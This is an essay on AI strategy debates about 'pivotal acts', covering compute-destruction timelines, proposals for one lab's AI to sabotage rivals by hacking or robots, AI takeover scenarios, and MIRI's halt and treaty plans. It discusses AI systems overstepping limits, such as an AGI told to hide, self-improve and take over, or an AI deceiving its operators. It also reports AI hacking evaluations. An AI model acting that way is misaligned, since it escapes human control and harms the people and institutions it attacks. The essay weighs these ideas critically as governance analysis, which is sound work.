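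A commenter on LessWrong argued that a pivotal act does not need a superhuman AI, because any person of average intelligence could think of launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky rejected this suggestion because the danger would return within a generation. He added that the world would be different by then but "it isn't obviously better".

Another participant thought the plan would fail anyway, arguing that if a pivotal act were workable with present knowledge, somebody would have thought of it and already be doing it. The commenter called this an incredibly bad argument, since by the same reasoning nobody could ever invent anything. The participant replied that inventors can build on one another's work for as long as they like, whereas a pivotal act has to succeed before somebody builds a dangerous AGI. The argument is a reason to doubt that an easy plan exists,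 but it doesn't show that any particular plan would fail. Yudkowsky's objection is more useful because it applies even if the attack succeeds.

His estimate of a "generation" favors the plan, since the estimates above are only four to eight years. Even if software improved by only 1.5 times a year, the old chips could do about 25,000 times as much after 25 years. A developer could also use more of the old chips. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A government that took over the whole stock could give one developer seven to ten times as much computing as OpenAI had, without making any new chips. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this alone would allow one to one and a half years of further growth at that rate.

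### If nobody makes another AI chip

Now suppose that the destruction never stops, as in Yudkowsky's version with permanent nanomachines, and that a thousandth of the world's AI computing survives. Developers could then recover only by making their software 1,000 times more efficient. If efficiency rises by a factor of k each year, this takes ln(1000)/ln(k) years, which is about 6.3 years for k = 3.

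If a thousandth of 50 million H100-equivalents survived, 50,000 would remain, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Anyone who could gather the remaining chips in one place could train a large model straight away.

The value of k matters far more than the exact number of surviving chips. The usual figure of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a similar rate, with the computing required for a given result halving every six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and another is based on the prices of AI models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

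Other measurements give very different results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including improvements made after pretraining. At the slow end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of about 1.6-fold per year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. These rates imply the following times to make up for a thousandfold loss.

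| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Fixed model size and data | 14.7 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| 16 times | Catching up with earlier models, low estimate | 2.5 |
| 60 times | Catching up with earlier models, high estimate | 1.7 |

The fastest rates probably do not apply to a new and dangerous AI, because they measure how quickly developers find cheaper ways to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Latecomers have advantages, such as training a small model on the answers of a large one. With most of the chips gone, nobody could build the expensive first version for others to imitate.

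These calculations would not apply to a dangerous AI that somebody had already trained. Copies of it on ordinary storage disks would survive the destruction of the chips, and its owners would need only enough chips to run it, which takes far less computing than training it.

The threefold rate may also be too high, because researchers need chips to improve their software. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training the models it released or running them for customers. Researchers would lose their AI assistants too. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents, valued at list prices, about every month.

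*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives a further reason to expect a slower rate. An earlier estimate was that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became, and found that these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, for a total of less than 100. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the figures differ because most of the gains came from innovations that help more as developers use more computing. These would help much less in a world with few chips. A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate it would take more than 16 years to make up for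 a thousandfold loss.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, doubted that limiting computing would by itself slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing their inventors had used. Half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that some innovations work at any scale, and that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developers came close to the leading models despite restrictions on the chips they could buy.

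These findings can be reconciled. Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, and a small laboratory can invent something that helps only on a large machine. DeepSeek's developers were short of chips by the standards of 2024, but they still had about 2,000 in one cluster. After the chips were gone, researchers would still have ideas that worked, many of them, but would probably gain less from them than they do now. A thousandfold loss would then delay a new system by more than 6.3 years, perhaps by twice as long.

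Two other things would slow the recovery. AI chips generally last for several years, so without replacements the surviving thousandth would shrink, and algorithms can't keep getting more efficient forever. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that algorithms become efficient enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, at which point nobody could control AI by controlling chips. If efficiency tripled every year, after about 13 years one H100 could do what now takes all of Colossus 2, but nobody knows whether any algorithm could be that efficient.

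### Time pressure without rivals

People might not get to use all the time they gained from the loss of the chips. One reason is what a writer on LessWrong calls "internal time pressure". Even after an AI has shut down every rival project, the people in charge may have their own reasons to hurry. Their coalition might be falling apart, for example, or voters might want the medicines and economic growth they expect from a more powerful AI. If the operators had destroyed the world's chips, every industry that used them would also be asking for replacements.

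The example starts from very favourable assumptions. Somebody called Dave launches a limited AI with the approval of the United Nations Security Council. It permanently stops all unauthorised projects and ensures that any later AI will do what its designers intend. Internal pressure then forces a worldwide electorate to decide quickly what a more powerful AI should pursue. One proposal is to add up everybody's preferences, adjusted so that each person's count about equally. This proposal has a flaw that nobody has found yet, though it would be obvious once pointed out.

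If this proposal wins, the AI slowly persuades people to live shorter lives and have fewer descendants. Everyone is comfortable, no one feels any pressure, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations. The designers added a safeguard, a simulated judge that can veto the plan, but the judge is too anxious to object to a world in which nobody suffers. The writer concludes that people should study now what a powerful AI ought to pursue, rather than rely on having time later.

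John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act that does not gain ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another commenter replied that Arbital's definition requires only a large improvement in the odds.

The story about Dave is invented, and its writer assumes the pressure is severe, so it is weak evidence of how likely such a rush would be. The calculations above estimate how long the world would be unable to build a dangerous AI. As the story illustrates, the time available for careful work could be much shorter, depending on whether those in charge could refuse demands to end the delay early.

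### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in an announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

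The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week.

Postponing the training run by six weeks slows Anthropic's progress by much less than six weeks, because its researchers continue to run experiments and use their existing models to help them. They can apply what they discover to the training run when it starts, and more chips will have arrived by then. The model will be later but probably better, which makes up for most of the lost time. A worldwide loss of chips would stop the experiments too, so six weeks without any chips would slow progress much more than six weeks without one training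 run.

The same model predicts longer delays from a rule that slows the research itself. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger new AI model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland's median estimate is that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the longer wait, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with the 60-day wait and 37 days with the 14-day one. These delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs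 with each new AI model. They are still short because researchers meanwhile use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Competition also limits the delay. If Anthropic stopped all its work for good, AI progress would be delayed by at most Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January.

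Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China. Destroying the chips but leaving the factories would not delay AI long enough by either standard, and a developer that slowed down alone would gain far less time.

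## One laboratory stopping its rivals

A developer whose AI could not design nanomachines might still use it to shut down competing projects in more ordinary ways. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described four in a 2022 essay. The AI could break into other developers' computers and destroy their data, direct small robots to wreck AI hardware without hurting anyone, or run a media campaign that led to a legal crackdown on the other companies. Its operators could also demonstrate its abilities and threaten to use it unless everyone else stopped.

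These routes require different abilities. Breaking into computers takes skill at finding flaws in software, which current AIs have. A persuasion campaign takes a detailed understanding of people, and Yudkowsky thought it more dangerous to give an AI this understanding than the ability to design nanosystems. Sabotage by robot requires a supply of robots and a way to get them into buildings on several continents. A threat requires some real capability to back it up and a safe place to make it from.

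Whichever route the developer chose, its AI would have to keep finding and stopping new projects after the first strike. Destroying every AI chip in the world would probably delay a new system by less than a year if the factories survived, and a raid on a few dozen companies would destroy far fewer chips.

Critch listed these methods to argue against them. At least a dozen people had seriously told Critch that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down the others by force. More had joked about it, saying, for example, that some laboratory "should just melt all the chip fabs", without making clear how serious they were. Critch wanted the jokes to stop as well, because they would frighten people more as AI became more powerful.

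### Critch's objection

Critch had heard an argument that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. The argument assumes that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe AGI if the first group leaves them running. Critch accepted both premises, but with the correction that the world, not one group, leaves the other projects running. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a company with a safe AGI doesn't have to stop the other projects itself. It will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and it can show these to influential people who have no stake in the contest and didn't believe such things were possible. Those people can help bring in regulation.

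Critch worried most about the harm a laboratory would cause by planning to stop its rivals, in the years before it acted. It would have to hire people who were willing to attack other companies, or who at least tolerated the idea. Such people would distrust neighbouring institutions, which would stop cooperating with them. As the team grew, some newcomers would disagree with the plan, and their colleagues would start to wonder who might betray it. If the team built a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could interfere, perhaps before anyone was sure the AI was safe. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that, from the chief executive's point of view, an employee willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good may one day take the AI and use it against the employer.

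Rivals would also hear of the plan, since people change jobs. They would learn that whoever finished first meant to decide everyone's future, including whose theory of alignment to rely on, and they might fear for their physical safety. Both are reasons to work faster and take more risks. MIRI's strategy depended on a leading project having time to spare for safety, and making its competitors hurry would use up that time.

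These are predictions about how people would behave. Critch gave no example of a laboratory that had gone wrong in this way, and believed that none of the successful ones (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) held the philosophy. The prediction about rivals is more convincing than the one about staff. A company that learned a competitor planned to destroy its computers would very likely react, but armies and intelligence services employ people who will do drastic things to outsiders and still trust one another.

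Critch thought humanity should have some means of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet or a reckless state close to building one, but objected to AGI developers planning this. One reason was that an AI they asked to design or carry out the attack might be deceiving them. Yudkowsky replied that jointly developing such a capability sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to try getting a ban on gain-of-function research first, which he said ought to be far easier.

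### The case for acting alone

Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. John Wentworth had raised the same example. The world had not banned this research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations of what it could do. He thought AI looked harder to regulate because its worst problems are difficult to notice, whereas everybody knows what a plague is, and because people stand to make a fortune from AI but not from gain-of-function research. This gives reason to doubt that a demonstration by an AI company would lead the world's governments to act together.

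One commenter thought governments might respond differently to an AI that could plainly overthrow them, because a dangerous virus threatens individuals more than states. Another pointed out that COVID-19 had strained both the American and Chinese governments. A few people liked the idea of campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for seeking a ban on dangerous AI.

Wentworth did not deny that planning to act alone would cause trouble, but complained that Critch had listed the difficulties without comparing them with those of getting all the major governments to carry out something effective together. Critch objected that Wentworth was still assessing the act by itself, as though a project could reach that point without causing fear and panic along the way. Wentworth understood the argument but replied that the comparison was what mattered, and that aiming for a unilateral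 act raises the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how everyone else reacts.

"Multiple orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold. Since no plan can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, Wentworth's claim requires the chance of joint action to be below 1 percent. One ban that did not happen is not enough evidence for so low a number. The comparison must also account for what happens when each plan fails. A failed negotiation would mostly lose time, while a failed attack on the world's AI companies could start a war.

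Wentworth also offered the analogy of a harmless virus that made people immune to all other viruses. Wentworth thought that anyone who had such a virus should obviously release it if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least ten years and people would die in the meantime. Few people would find this argument easy to dismiss, but it assumes that the virus works, and a laboratory with a new AGI would have only its own word that the AGI worked as advertised.

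Another defender of pivotal acts argued more cautiously that someone who thinks humanity will probably never need one may still put the chance that it will at 10 percent. If people come to see all such acts as villainous, in this defender's view, they give up on the future in those cases.

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. He was interested in a team that finds, perhaps unexpectedly, that it has an AI capable of destroying every competing project. This would mean that powerful AI has arrived, that other developers are probably close behind, and that existing regulation is too weak, since it did not stop this team. Alexander thought that if the team consists of good people who care about the world, it should take the opportunity. He argued that such a norm need not speed up the race, because bad actors would seize power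 with or without it, and good ones should be equally happy for another good team to go first. He shared Critch's worry about a team that acts before it is sure of its AI, but saw this as an ordinary matter of weighing the risk that the team's AI is misaligned today against the risk that somebody else releases a worse one while the team waits.

A commenter questioned the first step, arguing that an AI might be able to wreck all the competing projects merely because it had spent a month finding flaws in widely used software. That would not show that anything world-changing was about to happen. The norm is also flawed because it keeps the peace only among teams that can recognise one another as good, and most teams will consider themselves good. A rival that cannot tell which teams are good will see little difference between a company that would attack if it got the chance and one founded to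 attack.

Some of the disagreement is about how capable the AI would be. One reader suggested to Critch, who liked the framing, that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need nobody's permission, while a ruler with total political control would need no AI. Every realistic plan lies between these extremes, and the weaker the AI, the more political support the plan needs. A plan to sabotage rivals by ordinary means assumes a weaker AI than the nanomachine plan does, so a laboratory that chose it would depend more on other people's consent, which they would be very unlikely to give.

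### Pivotal processes and the "AI immune system"

Critch's alternative still aims for a pivotal outcome, a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, but has several states and companies each bring about part of it. Critch calls this a pivotal process, as distinct from a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the outcome.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and gains a network of non-nuclear emitters of electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics. The emitters shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design them, another might build them, and each country might install its own. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough, because the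 point was how it might come about. A process of this kind changes the world piece by piece, so people have a chance to notice mistakes. It does not convince everyone that a single laboratory is about to do something drastic, and it can employ ordinary people. Critch claimed that it was safer and more practical than the alternative, but did not predict that it would succeed.

Critch also agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform a pivotal act, but unlike Yudkowsky, he saw this as a reason not to give the task to a single agent.

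Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He asked whether they would use drones to kill its leaders and spare civilians, and who would control the drones. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient act would be. He thought nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening one until Critch described it in more detail.

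An engineer in the same discussion added details that weakened Critch's case. As far as the engineer knew, a non-nuclear pulse still needs an explosive charge, so a network of emitters would be much like a network of missiles that fire automatically, including at every false alarm. If the emitters belonged to the United States and the suspected AI were in Russia or China, the system would be attacking a nuclear power.

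The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could protect such a system from the AI it was meant to catch. The engineer argued that very secure computers already exist, such as those in satellites, which run fixed programs, accept almost no outside input, and check their results against duplicates. Another commenter objected that a detector of rogue AI could not be built like that, because it would need to take in enormous amounts of data, interpret it with complicated software, and receive regular updates as AI changed. Each of these would give an intruder a way in. The objection seems right, though it applies equally to a single laboratory that wants to police the world with its own AI.

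Emergency planners outside this circle have considered similar tools. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools as responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer chose measures that somebody could in principle take alone and at short notice. They are a last resort for the emergency that Critch's slow, shared process is meant to prevent.

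Yudkowsky's questions apply to any arrangement that stops everyone, and a process that leaves out the unwilling countries would not be pivotal. But he did not show that sharing the work makes no difference. A rule that fifty governments enforce still involves coercion, as tax law does, but most people would rather live under that than under whatever one company's AI decided. Critch did not explain how the fifty governments would come to agree.

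### Reaching every rival

A developer that acts alone has to stop all the others. If it had twenty rivals and its AI had a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the attempts were independent. In practice the attempts would not be independent. The same attack might work against all the companies that use the same software, but the first company to notice an attack could warn the rest.

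Another long comment, possibly by the engineer who criticised the immune system, went through the practical obstacles to sabotage. AI developers use different operating systems and versions, and some run private software that outsiders have never seen. Important networks may not be connected to the internet. Companies keep backups in other places to protect against extortion, so destroying their data once would achieve little. Damaging software rarely ruins the hardware it runs on, and no program can reach spare chips in a warehouse. A media campaign in the United States would not stop a state project in China. Governments do not usually give in to threats, and they could arrest or bomb the people responsible.

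The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. The centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and the worm was a plausible cause. In a later assessment, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered in February 2011, they put the loss at about 1,000 out of 9,000. The attack unsettled the Iranians and delayed the plant's expansion, but Iran went on accumulating enriched uranium. According to the Iran Times, they concluded that destroying centrifuges in this way "may be more difficult to do than commonly perceived".

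Two governments had thus prepared an attack on one type of machine at one site, and destroyed about a ninth of the centrifuges there. The loss mattered mainly because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all. Makers of AI chips have no such limit, and if output keeps growing as it did up to 2026, they could replace a ninth of the world's AI chips in about six weeks.

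Stuxnet's modest results, however, are a poor guide to the most a cyberattack could achieve. Its makers were human, and they seem to have wanted to stay hidden, which ruled out wrecking everything at once. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a route for them to find. An OpenAI model from July had failed every time.

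Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the test network had automatic defences but no security staff watching and responding, was smaller than most companies' networks, and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The test therefore shows that the models can get from a foothold to their goal, but not whether they could stay hidden, keep their access, or do lasting damage while people were trying to throw them out. A laboratory that wanted to stop its rivals would need to do all three, in many places at the same time.

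The institute regards the result as a minimum, and it has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. An AI a year from now may well be able to beat active defenders. But a company's closest rivals would be only a few months behind it, and they would have used nearly equal AIs to find and repair the flaws in their networks. Developers far enough behind to be easy targets are also the least likely to build a dangerous AI next.

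### What governments would do

Even after a successful attack, the laboratory would still be inside some country's borders. A reader of *AGI Ruin* asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team. Without that backing, the nearest authority would presumably arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AI, and order it to do something else. Others have added that a state that learned of the AI could seize it before the team acted. Critics in the discussion of Critch's essay concluded that the AI would have to be able to defeat every army in the world, and that its operators would then have to govern or persuade existing governments. They doubted that such an AI would be much easier to align than one with no limits on its task. A defender suggested that propaganda might avoid provoking governments. The critics replied that an AI able to persuade every government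 to comply would be running the world anyway.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He wrote that even if somebody solved alignment, he did not see how a team would realistically get into a position to carry out such an act. He thought that neither the owners of the large AI companies nor their governments would knowingly go along with it, though he expected them to keep making AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as the destruction didn't look deliberate. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He thought the political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

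The reader still worried that a small country like Singapore would come under immense pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property, and that larger countries would be tempted to take the AI and the team for themselves. Somebody else remarked that Singapore would be harder to threaten if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. That is true if the AI can do what the nanomachines were supposed to do, but an AI that can only break into computers would give its host much less protection.

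The reader had not realised that Yudkowsky's version of a pivotal act had a political problem, and also suggested that Arbital's page on pivotal acts should mention it. People who planned around a pivotal act had mostly worked on alignment, so if they succeeded, they might find that nobody had prepared the second half of the plan.

### Owners who hold back

Whereas Critch feared what a laboratory would do if it meant to act, Seth Herd, who works on alignment, worried in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that the first owners of an AGI would do nothing. Herd expected early AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because obedience is easier to achieve than good values and because people in charge like to stay in charge. If progress was fairly gradual, such an AGI could not make nanomachines. It would have to sabotage existing projects by breaking into their computers and then monitor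 the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war, and company executives might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of escalation would be greater.

More and more people would then own AGIs that could improve themselves. Herd compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although they would all be better off if nobody attacked. Sooner or later one owner would tell an AGI to hide while it makes itself smarter and builds up an industrial base, and then to take over. Nuclear deterrence is similar and has held so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

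A commenter pointed out a contradiction between the claims that whoever attacks first wins and that a pivotal act is too difficult. To win, an attacker would have to keep others from building new AIs, which would itself be a pivotal act. Herd answered that a pivotal act could succeed and still kill many people, so decent owners would put it off to avoid risking mass destruction, and someone with fewer scruples would go first. This answer resolves the contradiction but changes the argument. The danger is now that the person most willing to stop the other projects is the worst one to do it, rather than that nobody can stop them.

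After discussing the argument with readers, Herd came to think the danger of letting AGIs spread was so obvious that the first group to control one would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one. Herd hoped that people who had talked to a superhuman AI would see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium, using their AGI to help enforce it and promising to share the AGI's benefits.

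Herd's two forecasts conflict, and there is little evidence for choosing between them because nobody has yet been in the position he describes. If the first owners do hesitate, Alexander's norm would push them to act, so much would depend on their judgment of whether their AI is safe.

### A demonstration instead of an attack

In 2025 a campaigner who works to inform the public about existential risk from AI proposed a way for a laboratory to act without attacking anyone. The campaigner argued that plans to destroy chips leave out their most important part, because unless people understand why they may not replace their GPUs, they will rebel, and the AI will have to suppress them for as long as the ban lasts. An AI that can suppress all of humanity has many ways to prevent a rival AI, so destroying chips hardly matters.

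The proposal is called a "gentle foom", "foom" being slang for an AI that improves itself extremely fast. An aligned superintelligence would show that it could take over, then explain that the next one might kill everyone and that regulating AI and its hardware could prevent this. It would harm no one and try hard not to break any law or damage any property. It would then switch itself off and leave humanity to decide what to do next.

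Such a demonstration raises fewer problems of permission than sabotage does and gives rivals less to fear, but the AI would still need to be aligned. An AI that can demonstrate the ability to take over could actually do so, and its operators would be relying on it to stop and switch itself off. A slightly misaligned AI might also slant the explanation towards its own goals, and few people would be able to tell.

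The larger difficulty is the one Wentworth raised against Critch, whose hopes also rested on showing outsiders what AI can do. Part of what Critch foresaw has happened. AI companies now show a government institute abilities that hardly anyone expected a few years ago, and the institute publishes what it finds. So far, the response has been to restrict who may use them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept the more permissive version for security specialists it had approved. A demonstration of world-conquering power would be far more alarming than a break-in on a simulated network, and governments might react far more strongly. They might agree to stop, but they might also conclude that the country with the next such AI would rule the others, and hurry to build it when the first AI had been switched off and could not prevent them.

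## States stopping AI computing by agreement or by threat

Governments could limit the world's AI computing without an AGI, because the chips are expensive, come from a few factories, and sit mostly in buildings that satellites can see. Critch preferred a shared process to action by a single laboratory, but did not explain how dozens of governments would agree on such a process. Several groups have since worked out in detail what states might do, either together or by threatening each other. Using an AI to destroy chips adds the danger of the AI itself, so it needs some advantage over these plans to be worthwhile.

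### MIRI's four scenarios

In 2025, MIRI's governance team worked on how the world could deliberately stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four ways countries might respond to advanced AI.

In the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, governments build an "off switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI whenever they decide to. They later use it for a halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI that lasts until researchers can justify starting again. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades. They separate the switch from the halt because a government that doubts the danger of misalignment may still want the switch, for instance to keep terrorists from using AI.

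In the "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue to develop AI with little regulation, as in 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep progress slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each scenario, including "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers.

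| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two people who gave these ratings already wanted a halt, and their low ratings for a halt assume that it works. The ratings for the national project are more surprising, coming from MIRI. In 2017 MIRI hoped that a leading project with tight security would use a limited AGI to end the acute risk period. A national project is much the same plan with a government in charge, and MIRI staff now consider it very dangerous. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, prevent theft, avoid a war, keep its AI under control, and then not turn into a dictatorship.

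### How ready the tools are

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 measures that a halt might use and assessed the technology for each. They found no technical obstacle to 15 of them. Another 12 would need significant work, and eight did not yet have a working prototype.

Most of the measures that are ready are old-fashioned, such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers, and checking satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory has shut down. The least developed include chips that report their location or block forbidden work, and ways to monitor home computers. Governments could therefore impose a broad halt sooner than one that stops companies from training dangerous systems but lets them keep using AI.

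One plan in the same paper is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily check on each other, because advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on research or existing chips.

"Decades" looks optimistic for a moratorium that starts now, because the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents would all still work. The computing used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, a combined fifteenfold gain. If only the software gain continued, progress on a logarithmic scale would run at ln(3)/ln(15), or about 40 percent, of its old speed. An AI that was three years away would then take a little over seven, or less if a government pooled the existing chips for one developer. To gain decades, governments would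 also have to slow software research.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, and each could verify for itself that the other was complying.

The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need permission and inspectors would monitor the work. Smaller projects would face neither requirement. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI. People could keep using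 existing models.

To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption and informants, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak, 16 of them reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small company could experiment without supervision, but would need a long time to exceed the upper limit.

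Better software would undo this arrangement. If efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and those 16 chips could train it in a week. Even at 1.5-fold a year, this would happen in about 11 years. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but see no alternative, especially since progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or around two years of ordinary progress.

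They think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training uses only approved methods. This is still the weakest part of the treaty, because a researcher who has thought of a better algorithm is harder to detect than a large data centre, which needs its own power supply. Barnett's earlier finding that half of 36 important innovations would have been possible with eight H100s suggests that the researcher could also do much of the testing in private.

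Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, coalition members could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Yudkowsky had asked Critch what a shared process would do about an unwilling country. MIRI's reply is that the coalition would use force if necessary, though the main text does not specify what kind.

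MIRI also considered having all countries decommission their existing chips and chip factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the equipment for a dangerous AI, which would give the others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues left the chips in place so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. Their treaty is therefore far less destructive than melting every GPU, but a government that withdrew would have its data centres ready to use.

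The treaty also has to come early. Scher and colleagues thought it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, before anyone had trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents about every month in the autumn of 2026, so such a system may exist soon.

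### Whether a halt only moves the deadline

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued against relying on joint restraint. He wrote that if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would only delay the deadline for solving alignment, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Over time, weaker actors would become able to destroy the world with a smaller share of its computers. The only exception he allowed was a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. He did not treat this as a realistic prospect, and pointed out that some large AI laboratories had leaders who openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

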